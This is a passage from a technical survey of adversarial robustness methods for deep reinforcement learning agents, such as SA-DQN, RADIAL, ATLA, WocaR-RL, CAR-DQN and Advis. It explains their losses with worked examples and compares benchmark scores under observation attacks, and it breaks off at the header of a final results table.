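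Because the student trains with cross-entropy, its outputs are scores for choosing an action and need not predict returns. Fischer and colleagues found cross-entropy more suitable than training the student to copy the Q-values with a squared error. The Q-network still predicts returns, but for its own greedy policy, so its predictions may not match the student's returns where the student picks a different action.

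Under a four-step PGD attack, the student scored 27.9 on Freeway (29.3 without an attack) and 9,293 on Road Runner (11,920 without), while a standard agent scored 0 on both. On BankHeist, the student's clean score was about half the standard agent's, 113 against 222. Both numbers are low because training lasted only four million frames. Later papers usually quote higher BankHeist scores for RS-DQN, 239 clean and 191 attacked. Those scores come from a separate experiment in which an adversary also perturbed the observations during training, in a direction that reinforced the agent's chosen action.

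### The SA-DQN penalty

Zhang and colleagues kept a single network and added a robustness penalty to its loss. In their method, SA-DQN, $a^*(s)$ is the greedy action on the true observation, and the penalty on a batch of states is

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_s \max\left\{\max_{\hat s \in B(s)}\, \max_{a \ne a^*(s)} \big[Q_\theta(\hat s,a) - Q_\theta(\hat s,a^*(s))\big],\; -c\right\}.$$

The expression in square brackets is the Q-value of another action minus that of $a^*$ when the agent sees $\hat s$. If the largest such difference is positive, some perturbation changes the greedy action. If it is negative, no perturbation does, and its absolute value is the margin that remains under the worst perturbation. The floor $-c$ stops the penalty from falling further once the margin reaches $c$. Zhang and colleagues describe $c$ only as a small positive constant.

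The network minimises the temporal-difference loss plus $\kappa\mathcal{R}$, with $\kappa$ equal to 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02. One version of SA-DQN searches for the maximum over $\hat s$ with PGD, and another computes an upper limit on it with a tighter form of bound propagation. Training runs for 1.5 million steps without the penalty. The budget then rises from zero to 1/255 over four million steps and stays there for the last half million. Training took 40 to 50 hours on one graphics card, compared with 15 for a standard agent.

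In state C from the earlier sections, the correct values are 10.0, 9.9 and 2.0. Suppose the adversary can show the network only one false observation, for which the network outputs 9.8, 10.1 and 2.3, and let $c = 1$. Under attack, the value of action 2 exceeds that of action 1 by 0.3, so the penalty is 0.3. The table shows how some changes to the network's outputs affect the penalty.

| Change | Values on the true observation | Values on the false observation | Penalty |
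|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0, 9.9, 2.0 | 9.8, 10.1, 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Add 100 to every value | 110.0, 109.9, 102.0 | 109.8, 110.1, 102.3 | 0.3 |
| Remove the effect of the perturbation | 10.0, 9.9, 2.0 | 10.0, 9.9, 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Raise action 1 by 1.3 | 11.3, 9.9, 2.0 | 11.1, 10.1, 2.3 | −1 |
| Lower action 2 by 1.3 | 10.0, 8.6, 2.0 | 9.8, 8.8, 2.3 | −1 |
| Lower action 2 by 9 | 10.0, 0.9, 2.0 | 9.8, 1.1, 2.3 | −1 |

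Action 1 is greedy on the true observation in every row, so none of these changes affects the clean return. Removing the effect of the perturbation is ideal, because the values are then correct and the attack no longer works, but this lowers the penalty only to −0.1. To lower it to −1, the network has to widen the gap between actions 1 and 2 to at least 1, when the true gap is 0.1. Widening the gap makes the Q-values wrong without changing the agent's behaviour in state C, with or without an attack, so it can't raise the expected reward.

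The penalty is also the same whether the value of action 2 drops by 1.3 or by 9, although a drop of 9 ranks it below action 3, a far worse action. Nor does the penalty change if every value is 100 too high. None of this would matter much in a classifier, because scores that are further apart than necessary still give the right label.

In state D, where the true values are 10.0, 1.0 and 0.5, accurate values satisfy the penalty by a wide margin. The penalty therefore pushes the values away from their true values mainly in states with small action gaps, where a single flip reduces the return least. The temporal-difference loss counteracts this distortion, and a later section shows which effect is stronger.

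### Penalising the policy and leaving the critic alone

SA-PPO is the version of the method for agents with a policy network. Its penalty is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence that a perturbation can cause between the agent's action probabilities:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{PPO}} = \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big).$$

For the usual Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, this divergence is half the squared shift in the mean action, measured in standard deviations. If the force on a joint has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a perturbation shifts its mean by 0.3, the penalty is $\tfrac12(0.3/0.5)^2 = 0.18$. Plain gradient ascent cannot find the worst $\hat s$ if it starts from $s$, because the divergence is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore added random noise to the search, or again used an upper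 bound.

The separate value network learns to match the returns that the agent collects, and the penalty's gradient never reaches its weights. The penalty affects it only indirectly, by changing the policy whose returns it learns. SA-DDPG works the same way, even though its critic estimates Q-values. A robustness penalty therefore doesn't have to act on an agent's Q-values. SA-DQN's penalty does because the agent has no other network from which to choose an action.

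On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure with 376 numbers in its observation, SA-PPO raised the clean return from 5,271 to 6,624 and the lowest return under five attacks from 884 to 6,074. On Hopper, the lowest return rose less, from 733 to 1,403. None of the five attacks used an adversary trained by reinforcement learning, because that method only appeared the following year.

SA-PPO shares a weakness with SA-DQN, which is that the penalty doesn't depend on the consequences of changing the action. A shift of 0.3 in a force incurs the same penalty whether the robot is standing safely or about to fall.

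### Weighting each overlap by the difference in value

RADIAL, which appeared in 2021, brings those consequences into the loss. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, start from the observation that a flip between two almost equally good actions is not a problem. They use interval bound propagation to compute the highest value $\overline{Q}(s,y)$ and the lowest value $\underline{Q}(s,y)$ that each action $y$ can have within the budget. If $a$ is the action that the agent took in $s$, the loss is

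$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_y D(s,y)\,\max\left(0,\; \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac12 D(s,y)\right)\right],$$

$$D(s,y) = \max\big(0,\; Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\big).$$

The first factor, $D(s,y)$, is the estimated value lost by taking $y$ instead of $a$. The second factor measures how far the two actions' intervals overlap, plus a safety margin of half the difference in value. The training step treats $D$ as a constant, so the network can't reduce the loss by shrinking $D$ directly. The full training loss is a weighted average of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ and the temporal-difference loss.

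Suppose a perturbation can move every value by up to 3 in either direction. In state C, action 2 can then reach 12.9 while action 1 can fall to 7.0. The overlap plus the margin is $12.9 - 7.0 + 0.05 = 5.95$, and the weight of 0.1 reduces it to about 0.6. In state D, action 2 reaches only 4.0, so the intervals don't overlap. But the margin is 4.5, so the sum is $4.0 - 7.0 + 4.5 = 1.5$, and the weight of 9 raises it to 13.5. SA-DQN's penalty, computed from the same intervals with $c = 1$, is instead larger for state C than for state D.

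| Actions compared | Difference in value | SA-DQN penalty | RADIAL loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 in state C | 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 2 in state D | 9 | −1 (the floor) | 13.5 |

More generally, if every value can move by $h$, an action that is worse by $D$ adds $D(2h - D/2)$ to the loss when $D$ is below $4h$ and nothing otherwise. The contribution peaks at $D = 2h$, where the intervals just touch. RADIAL's loss therefore gives the most weight to the actions that lose the most value among those an attack can reach or nearly reach, and little or no weight to near-ties and actions far out of reach.

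This restores part of the information that the label-style penalty discards, because $D$ is the network's estimate of how much worse each wrong action is. With RADIAL's margin, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is also exactly zero if perturbations have no effect on the values, even for a near-tie, so a network with correct and steady values can't reduce its loss further. SA-DQN's penalty would still fall if the gap in state C widened.

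It restores only part because the weights come from the network itself. If the network wrongly assigns action 3 nearly the same Q-value as action 1, RADIAL will give little weight to a flip between them, even if that flip greatly lowers the return. Lowering the value of a losing action still reduces the overlap, as it does the SA-DQN penalty, and nothing in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ compares a Q-value with an actual return.

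### Atari scores

In 2021, Oikarinen and colleagues tested both methods on the four games Zhang and colleagues had used. They trained the robust agents with a budget of 1/255 and then attacked them with ten-step PGD at that budget and at larger ones.

| Game | Agent | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Standard | 21 | −21 | −21 | −21 |
| | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −20 |
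| | RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | Standard | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | Standard | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| Road Runner | Standard | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

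At the perturbation budget used in training, RADIAL and SA-DQN both kept nearly all of their clean score, far more than training with perturbed observations did. RADIAL outperformed SA-DQN mainly at larger budgets, especially on Road Runner. It also trained faster, taking 17 hours in total compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

However, PGD in this test searches only for perturbations that change the greedy action, and on Freeway it sometimes raised the score. Oikarinen and colleagues took this to mean the attack was weak and added a harsher test, the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, the agent must take the lowest-valued action that the computed bounds do not rule out. Under this test, SA-DQN's score on Road Runner fell from 44,300 to 0, while RADIAL's stayed at 45,770. Loose bounds could account for some of that drop, since they may fail to rule out actions that no real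 perturbation can produce.

The standard agents' terrible scores are partly due to their use of deep Q-networks. An undefended agent with a policy network, trained with A3C, kept 31,040 of its 34,420 points on Road Runner at 1/255. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the agent's network design and more random training made it less sensitive to small changes. Its score still fell to about 3,000 at 3/255, so it wasn't robust to larger changes.

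### One bound behind several penalties

The most recent comparison of these penalties dates from September 2026 and covers PPO agents on three MuJoCo tasks. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, derive the penalties from bounds on one quantity, the gap between the clean return $J(\pi)$ and the return under the strongest attack, $J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$. For the SA penalty the bound is

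$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{TV}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\text{wc}})\big].$$

This bound revises the earlier theorem of Zhang and colleagues, whose constant was about 1% too small at $\gamma = 0.99$. More usefully, it replaces the maximum over all states with an average over the states the unattacked agent visits. For a greedy agent, the bound now shrinks when flips are rare, although it still does not account for how much each flip reduces the return.

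RADIAL's version for PPO differs from the one for deep Q-networks. It computes the ordinary PPO loss as if a perturbation had given every better-than-average action its lowest possible probability and every worse-than-average action its highest. Andam and colleagues show that this corresponds to the first term of a second bound:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi^{\text{wc}}}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big] + \frac{2\gamma\max|A^\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{TV}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\text{wc}})\big].$$

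Here $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the advantage, the Q-value of an action minus the value of the state, so the first term adds up the value lost through the actions chosen under attack. The second term is the SA penalty again, which accounts for an attacked agent reaching different states. A similar bound holds for WocaR-RL, a method based on worst-case Q-values. Andam and colleagues conclude that this explains why adding the SA penalty to the other methods makes agents more robust.

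The explanation is reasonable, but the bound is loose. Take $\gamma = 0.99$, a largest advantage of 9.5, and an attack that flips 1% of a greedy agent's actions. If each flip loses 9 in value, the first term is 9 and the second is 1,881. A bound this far above any plausible drop in return can help identify which terms belong in a training loss, but it is little help in choosing their weights.

Andam and colleagues adjust the penalty weight during training. Adding a penalty with a fixed weight is the same as solving a constrained problem with a fixed Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily violations of the constraint are penalised. In their method, the agent maximises its clean return subject to a limit on the estimated loss under attack, for example 20% of the return. The weight rises while the estimate exceeds the limit and falls when the estimate is below it.

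To test the agents, the researchers trained 2,328 attackers for each method on each task. The table gives the clean return and the lowest return under three kinds of attack.

| Training | HalfCheetah, clean | HalfCheetah, lowest | Hopper, clean | Hopper, lowest | Walker2d, clean | Walker2d, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
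| RADIAL and SA | 5,272 | 4,614 | 2,877 | 1,054 | 4,588 | 3,977 |
| SA, adaptive weight | 4,983 | 4,802 | 2,276 | 1,074 | 5,763 | 3,866 |
| RADIAL and SA, adaptive weight | 5,903 | 3,728 | 2,617 | 1,487 | 5,585 | 4,644 |

Neither penalty is reliable alone. On Walker2d, the SA agent has the best clean return in the table and the worst return under attack. Combining the penalties helps greatly on Walker2d but does slightly worse than SA alone on Hopper. An adaptive weight gives the best result on all three tasks, though with a different penalty on HalfCheetah than on Walker2d and Hopper.

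Each figure describes a single agent, which Andam and colleagues picked from a larger set because it did best under attack, and returns varied widely between episodes. The finer rankings may therefore be unreliable. The experiments include no Q-networks, so they don't show whether SA-DQN or RADIAL is the better choice for an agent that acts on Q-values.

### Natural changes to the image

All of these methods protect against small changes to individual pixels. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tests whether agents trained with them also cope with changes that can be made without knowledge of the network, such as a brighter screen, a slight rotation, a shift by a pixel or two, blur, or compression artifacts. The study tested standard, SA-DQN and RADIAL agents on Atari games and measured the fall in score as a share of the largest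 possible fall.

When she varied the strength of the changes, the standard agents performed better than the adversarially trained ones over a wide range of brightness, contrast, rotation and compression settings. For example, raising the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 wiped out almost all of the adversarially trained agent's performance but had a negligible effect on the standard agent.

A second comparison, on BankHeist and Pong, is much less clear. It used settings that Korkmaz had taken from her tests of standard agents, and all three kinds of agent did so badly under most of these settings that it is hard to rank them. The main exception, which favours robust training, was blur on BankHeist, where the SA-DQN agent suffered 0.3% of its possible loss, compared with 98% for both the standard and the RADIAL agent.

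The brightness result is consistent with what SA-DQN and RADIAL were built to do. A budget of 1/255 lets each pixel change by one level on the usual 256-level scale, while the brightness shifts were 3.1 to 20 levels. Size may not be the whole explanation, though, because on BankHeist both methods kept more than 85% of their score under PGD at five levels. Korkmaz suggests that the kind of change also matters. Adversarial perturbations mainly add fine detail, while brightness and geometric changes mostly affect an image's coarse structure, and training against one kind may leave an agent more vulnerable to the other. She confirmed with frequency measurements that the changes differ in this way, but did not test whether the difference causes the weakness.

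Two 2024 papers by Korkmaz extend the criticism. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that perturbations computed on a standard agent also work on SA-DQN agents. They caused 40% of the possible loss on Road Runner, 76% on BankHeist and 100% on Pong, while random noise caused between 2% and 6%. The Pong perturbations were presumably larger than 1/255, because Zhang and colleagues had proved that no perturbation within that limit could change any of their own agent's actions in the test episodes. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the directions in which a small change to the image most quickly pushes an agent away from its greedy action. Robustly trained agents still had such directions, but these differed from a standard agent's and fluctuated far more over time.

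Korkmaz concludes that robustly trained agents are neither robust nor able to generalise as well as standard ones. The claim about robustness holds if "robust" means robust to any change that a person would barely notice, but the claim about generalisation is too sweeping. Oikarinen and colleagues trained ordinary and RADIAL PPO agents on 200 levels of three computer-generated games, then tested them on the full range of levels, most of them new. Without an attack, the RADIAL agents scored the same as ordinary agents on Fruitbot (26.1) and CoinRun (about 6.7), and slightly lower on Jumper (3.9 against 4.2). On the training levels, they scored lower than ordinary agents in all three games, so robust training reduced performance more on familiar levels than on unfamiliar ones.

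## Adversarial training on worst-case values

SA-DQN and RADIAL add a penalty to the ordinary Q-learning loss. A second family of methods instead changes the return that the agent learns to maximise or predict, so that training accounts for the effects of future attacks.

### Clean and worst-case Q-values

The most direct approach is to learn worst-case Q-values. Take a policy $\pi$ that picks one action for each observation, and let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s)$ be the set of actions that the adversary can make it take in state $s$. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, prove that the worst-case Q-value $\underline{Q}^\pi$ is the unique solution of

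$$\underline{Q}^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\min_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline{Q}^\pi(s',a').$$

The minimum covers only actions the adversary can make the agent take. If no perturbation changes the agent's action in any state, each state has only one such action, and the worst-case value equals the clean value.

In the two-state example, suppose the adversary can make A look like B but can't disguise B. Unless it is deceived, the agent goes when it is in A and stays when it is in B.

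| State | Action | Clean Q-value | Worst-case Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 17.2 | 10 |
| A | go | 18 | 18 |
| B | stay | 20 | 20 |
| B | go | 16.2 | 9 |

Staying in A for one step is worth 17.2 if the adversary does not interfere afterwards. If the adversary disguises A from the next step on, the agent stays in A forever and collects a return of 10. Both values are correct because they predict the return under different conditions.

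Repeated updates converge to the worst-case values, as they did for the return under attack. Starting from the clean value of 17.2, the first update for staying in A gives $1 + 0.9 \times 17.2 = 16.48$. The second gives 15.83, and later updates approach 10.

### Training the agent and the adversary in turn

An agent can also learn to maximise its return under attack without estimating worst-case Q-values. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which repeats two phases. In the first, the agent plays against a fixed adversary and updates its policy with PPO. In the second, the agent stays fixed while the adversary, the SA-RL attacker described earlier, updates its policy to lower the agent's reward.

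ATLA trains a value network instead of a Q-network. This network predicts the agent's return against the current adversary, which is not necessarily the lowest possible return because the adversary is still learning too. It takes the perturbed observations as input, and training it on the true states instead produced worse agents.

Because an attacked agent can benefit from memory, Zhang and colleagues also tried ATLA with a recurrent network, and with the SA penalty added. They trained 21 agents for each method and reported the one with median robustness. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under six kinds of attack.

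| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| SA penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA, memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA, memory, SA penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

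ATLA without memory lowered the clean return by 14% to 30%. Adding memory recovered part of that loss on every task and also improved the return under attack. On Ant, which has 111 inputs, ATLA gave little protection until Zhang and colleagues added the SA penalty. They argue that the two techniques address different weaknesses, since the penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes, while training against the adversary teaches the agent to avoid risky situations.

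An agent trained against one adversary may still be vulnerable to another. When Liang and colleagues used PA-AD to attack agents like those in the last row, the lowest return fell to 2,576 on HalfCheetah and 220 on Ant. Sun and colleagues had already proposed training agents against PA-AD, a method called PA-ATLA. Agents trained this way earned 3,840 on HalfCheetah and 2,986 on Ant under the same attack. On Walker2d, however, the PA-ATLA agent learned to jump on one leg, which Liang and colleagues suggest may be a sign of overfitting to its attacker.

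### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

WocaR-RL, the method of Liang and colleagues, learns worst-case values from ordinary experience. For the next state in each recorded step, bound propagation gives the range of scores each action can have within the budget. An action remains a candidate if its highest possible score exceeds the lowest possible score of every other action. A separate network, the worst-attack critic, learns to predict the reward plus the discounted lowest worst-case value among the candidates.

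Loose bounds make this estimate too pessimistic, because they may include actions that no real perturbation can cause. In the example above, suppose the bounds fail to rule out "go" in B. The computed worst-case value of staying in B then falls from 20 to 2, as if the adversary could disguise both states. With exact training, the critic would therefore learn a lower bound on the worst-case value.

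The version for deep Q-networks trains three networks. One predicts clean returns in the usual way, and the second is the worst-attack critic. The agent acts on a third, which learns from a mixture of the other two:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\max_{a'}\left[(1-w)\,Q_{\text{clean}}(s',a') + w\,\underline{Q}(s',a')\right].$$

The weight $w$ starts at 0 and rises to 0.5. (The published pseudocode swaps the two weights, but the surrounding text only makes sense in this order.) Suppose the next state offers a narrow bridge, worth 10 without an attack and 2 under one, and a longer road, worth 8 and 7 respectively. At $w = 0.5$ the bridge scores 6 and the road 7.5, so the agent learns to value the road more. The bridge would score higher if $w$ were below 2/7.

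At $w = 0.5$, the third network's values describe an agent that takes two actions and then has an equal chance of being attacked for the rest of the episode or never again. This description is approximate because the clean network's values are for an agent that follows that network's own greedy actions. Neither a clean run nor a run under attack would be a fair test of the third network's values.

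WocaR-DQN also applies the SA penalty to this network, with more weight on states where the best and worst actions differ more in value. That weight is 8 in state C from the earlier sections and 9.5 in state D, although a flip to the second-best action lowers the value by 0.1 in C and by 9 in D. The weighting therefore does little to distinguish states where such a flip is harmless from states where it is dangerous when a third action has a very low value.

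On BankHeist, the PA-AD attack with a budget of 3/255 lowered the score to 489 for SA-DQN, 508 for RADIAL and 754 for WocaR-DQN. Without an attack, these agents scored 1,245, 1,178 and 1,220, and a standard agent scored 1,308. There is less evidence that the critic's estimates are accurate. On Walker2d and Ant, the estimates rose and fell with the actual return under PA-AD, but reward normalisation put the two on different scales, so the comparison can confirm only that they follow the same trend.

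### Keeping the clean value as the target

CAR-DQN, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts from a Bellman operator with an adversary in it, yet it aims to learn clean values. The operator is

$$(\mathcal{T}_{\text{car}}Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\min_{\hat s'\in B(s')}Q\Big(s',\,\arg\max_{a'}Q(\hat s',a')\Big).$$

The agent takes the action that looks best under the false observation $\hat s'$, and the operator evaluates that action in the true state $s'$. If perturbations never change the best action, as Li and colleagues assume, the minimum at $Q = Q^*$ equals $\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$, so $Q^*$ satisfies the equation. The assumption fails in the two-state example because A can look like B. The operator then assigns a value of $0.9 \times 17.2 = 15.48$ to going from B to A, instead of 16.2.

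With this assumption in place, Li and colleagues return to the ordinary Bellman equation and change how training measures errors. The aim is to keep the network's largest error small, because the earlier example with slivers showed that a small average error is not enough. Nobody can measure the distance to $Q^*$ directly, but the Bellman error, the difference between a Q-value and its expected target, limits it:

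$$\max_{s,a}|Q - Q^*| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}|\mathcal{T}Q - Q|,$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the ordinary Bellman operator. To see why, split $Q - Q^*$ into $Q - \mathcal{T}Q$ and $\mathcal{T}Q - \mathcal{T}Q^*$. The second part is at most $\gamma$ times the largest value error, and rearranging gives the bound. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest Bellman error of 0.01, every Q-value is within 1 of its correct value. A small average Bellman error gives no such guarantee.

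The largest error over all states is impossible to compute for an Atari game. CAR-DQN's practical loss for one recorded step is

$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\left|\,r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(\hat s,a;\theta)\right|.$$

Much like adversarial training of a classifier, the method perturbs the input and keeps the target for the original input, but here the target is an estimate that changes during training. Within a batch, steps with larger errors get more weight. With the default setting, errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 would get weights of about 22%, 24% and 54%.

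Unlike SA-DQN's penalty, CAR-DQN's loss doesn't fall just because the action gap widens. In state C, raising action 1's value by 1.3 reduced SA-DQN's penalty to its minimum. If action 1's target is its correct value of 10.0, the same change raises CAR-DQN's error for that action from 0.2 to 1.3. CAR-DQN's loss is zero when the network gives the correct value under every perturbation.

Using one target for the whole neighbourhood assumes that neighbouring states have similar values. Li and colleagues prove that the practical loss may differ from the intended loss by as much as the target varies across the neighbourhood. They warn that reducing the practical loss below that variation could increase the intended loss.

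Their experiments also let us distinguish two meanings of "largest error". The table gives the clean score, then the score under a PGD attack of 1/255.

| Training loss | Freeway | BankHeist | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on true observations | 33.9 / 0 | 1,326 / 27 | 43,795 / 0 |
| Worst perturbation of each observation, averaged over the batch | 31.5 / 30.9 | 1,326 / 1,316 | 40,890 / 36,760 |
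| The same, with more weight on larger errors | 33.3 / 33.2 | 1,356 / 1,357 | 49,500 / 48,230 |
| The same, using only the largest error in the batch | 31.6 / 31.5 | 1,308 / 1,289 | 25,160 / 24,540 |

Nearly all the protection comes from searching for the worst perturbation of each observation. Weighting the larger errors in a batch more heavily helps further, mostly on Road Runner, but using only the largest error roughly halves the score there. The results therefore give much clearer support for controlling the largest error around each state than for controlling the largest error over all states.

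PGD only searches for perturbations that change the greedy action, so these scores don't measure how well CAR-DQN performs against a learned adversary. A later section examines how accurate CAR-DQN's values are. In 2025, Li and colleagues extended the approach to PPO.

### One critic for both sides

ATLA suits methods like PPO, which learn from experience collected by the current agent. Off-policy actor-critic methods reuse experience from many older versions of the agent, which ATLA's adversary can't easily learn from. WocaR-RL is also hard to transfer to these methods. In *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024), applying WocaR-RL's techniques directly made training collapse as the attack budget grew, even with tighter bounds.

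Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, use a single critic for the agent and the adversary. Since the adversary's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, the value to the adversary of showing $\hat s$ in state $s$ is

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,\hat s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat s)}\left[Q(s,a)\right].$$

If the agent would respond to $\hat s$ with an action worth 8, showing it $\hat s$ is worth −8 to the adversary. For a fixed agent, Nakanishi and colleagues prove that the agent's and adversary's worst-case state values differ only in sign, so the adversary needs no reinforcement learning of its own.

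Their adversary is deliberately milder than the strongest one, because it is penalized for departing from a random choice among the allowed observations. Suppose one observation leads to an action worth 10 and another to an action worth 8. The strongest adversary always shows the second, and a random one gives an average of 9. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty of weight 1, the adversary does best by showing the second 88% of the time, for an average of 8.24.

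The critic's values also include this penalty, which raises the figure to 8.57, and the underlying algorithm's bonus for random actions. They are therefore not pure predictions of return, even under this adversary.

### Reweighting episodes without an attack

The newest method, Advis, has no worst-case Q-function at all. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, estimate the return under attack from episodes in which nobody attacked the agent. Bound propagation gives a range for the policy's average action in each state. From this range, Advis computes the same worst-case action probabilities, $\pi^{\text{wc}}$, as RADIAL's version for PPO. It then multiplies each episode's return by

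$$\rho = \prod_t \frac{q_t}{p_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the policy playing the episode gave to the action it took at step $t$, and $q_t$ is the probability of the same action under $\pi^{\text{wc}}$. Episodes that an attack would make more common count for more. The training loss either raises the resulting estimate directly or penalises its distance from the clean return.

These products become unstable over long episodes. After 100 steps, the weight is about 0.00003 if every action is 0.9 times as likely under attack, and about 13,800 if every action is 1.1 times as likely. Andam and colleagues therefore use short windows of each episode, estimators with less variance, and a budget that grows slowly during training. The policy being evaluated is also somewhat artificial. Since $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ sets the probability of each action separately, its probabilities need not add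 up to 1, and there may be no single perturbation that produces them all.

On HalfCheetah, Advis had a clean return of 4,781 and a lowest return of 4,111 under 2,328 attackers. The corresponding returns were 2,600 and 1,569 on Hopper, and 4,627 and 2,155 on Walker2d. Its lowest return was higher than those of five other methods on every task, but its clean return was lower than theirs on Hopper and lower than all but RADIAL's on Walker2d. The adaptive penalties from the previous section did better on HalfCheetah and Walker2d under the same number of attackers.

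The methods' rankings change drastically from one paper to another. The table gives the lowest return on HalfCheetah, with the same perturbation budget throughout.

| Method | Liang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Andam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 2,512 | 1,443 | 3,796 |
| RADIAL | 2,674 | 1,327 | 4,028 |
| ATLA | 2,576 | not tested | 343 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,840 | not tested | 1,934 |
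| WocaR-RL | 4,269 | 2,270 | −89 |

WocaR-RL comes first in two columns and last in the third. Stronger testing may explain part of this. Andam and colleagues used 6 to 14 times as many attacker settings as earlier work, and found that the best settings against one defence often fail against another. But they also changed the agents, using feedforward networks, a newer version of the simulator and no added SA penalty. They report that the published WocaR-RL code omits the state weights described in the paper. The figure of −89 is therefore weak evidence against the original method, but it is a good reason not to rely on 4,269.

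### Regret and beliefs

Maximising the worst case can make an agent needlessly cautious. Suppose one route is worth 10 without an attack and 2 under attack, while another is worth 3 either way. An agent that maximises the worst case takes the second route, giving up 7 without an attack to gain 1 under attack. Regret is the difference between the best return available in the actual conditions and the return obtained. The first route's largest regret is 1 and the second's is 7, so an agent that minimises its largest regret takes the first. Belaire and colleagues describe Protected, a method that prepares several policies and then learns which to use by minimising regret over about 800 complete episodes under attack. They object that a self-driving car can't wait for a catastrophe before it adapts.

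Their own belief-based objective, the adversarial counterfactual error, measures how much return the agent could lose by trusting its current observation. In the PPO version, one network predicts the ordinary return and a second predicts the accumulated error. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of that error from each action's advantage, so the agent can avoid risky situations without changing its value network's predictions. Andam and colleagues left the method out of their results because it had not converged after two million training steps.

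### Why training against the strongest adversary gets stuck

In Li and colleagues' model, perturbations never change the best action, so ordinary and worst-case training have the same best policy. In their MuJoCo experiments, however, training against the strongest adversary made agents more robust but greatly reduced their return without perturbations.

They attribute this to where gradient training stops. Neither kind of training is sure to reach the best policy. Li and colleagues prove only that worst-case training approaches a stationary policy, which no small change improves to first order but which can be much worse than the best policy. Their proof also relies on smoothness assumptions that a neural network may not satisfy.

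The strongest adversary can create more such stopping points. For example, three policies in a row might have clean returns of 50, 75 and 100, so ordinary training can improve steadily from the first to the third. If the middle policy is fragile, the returns under attack might be 45, 20 and 100. Worst-case training then stops at the first policy, because every small step towards the third lowers the return under attack.

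Li and colleagues found this pattern in a toy problem with two states and two actions, where training from about a third of starting policies ended at a poor stationary policy. They also proved that in some problems the robust policies are joined only through a single policy, so training can easily fail to reach the better ones.

Their remedy, BARPO, trains against an adversary that looks for the observation that changes the agent's action probabilities most, rather than directly minimising the return. The SA penalty uses the same search but penalises the change itself, whereas BARPO trains the agent to earn a high return under the chosen perturbation. In the three-policy example, this milder adversary might lower the middle policy's return only to 60, which would let training pass through it to the best policy. The full method also includes the ordinary PPO objective.

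Each cell gives the clean return and the lowest return under six attacks, for the median of 17 agents in the case of BARPO.

| Task | Ordinary training | Strongest adversary | BARPO |
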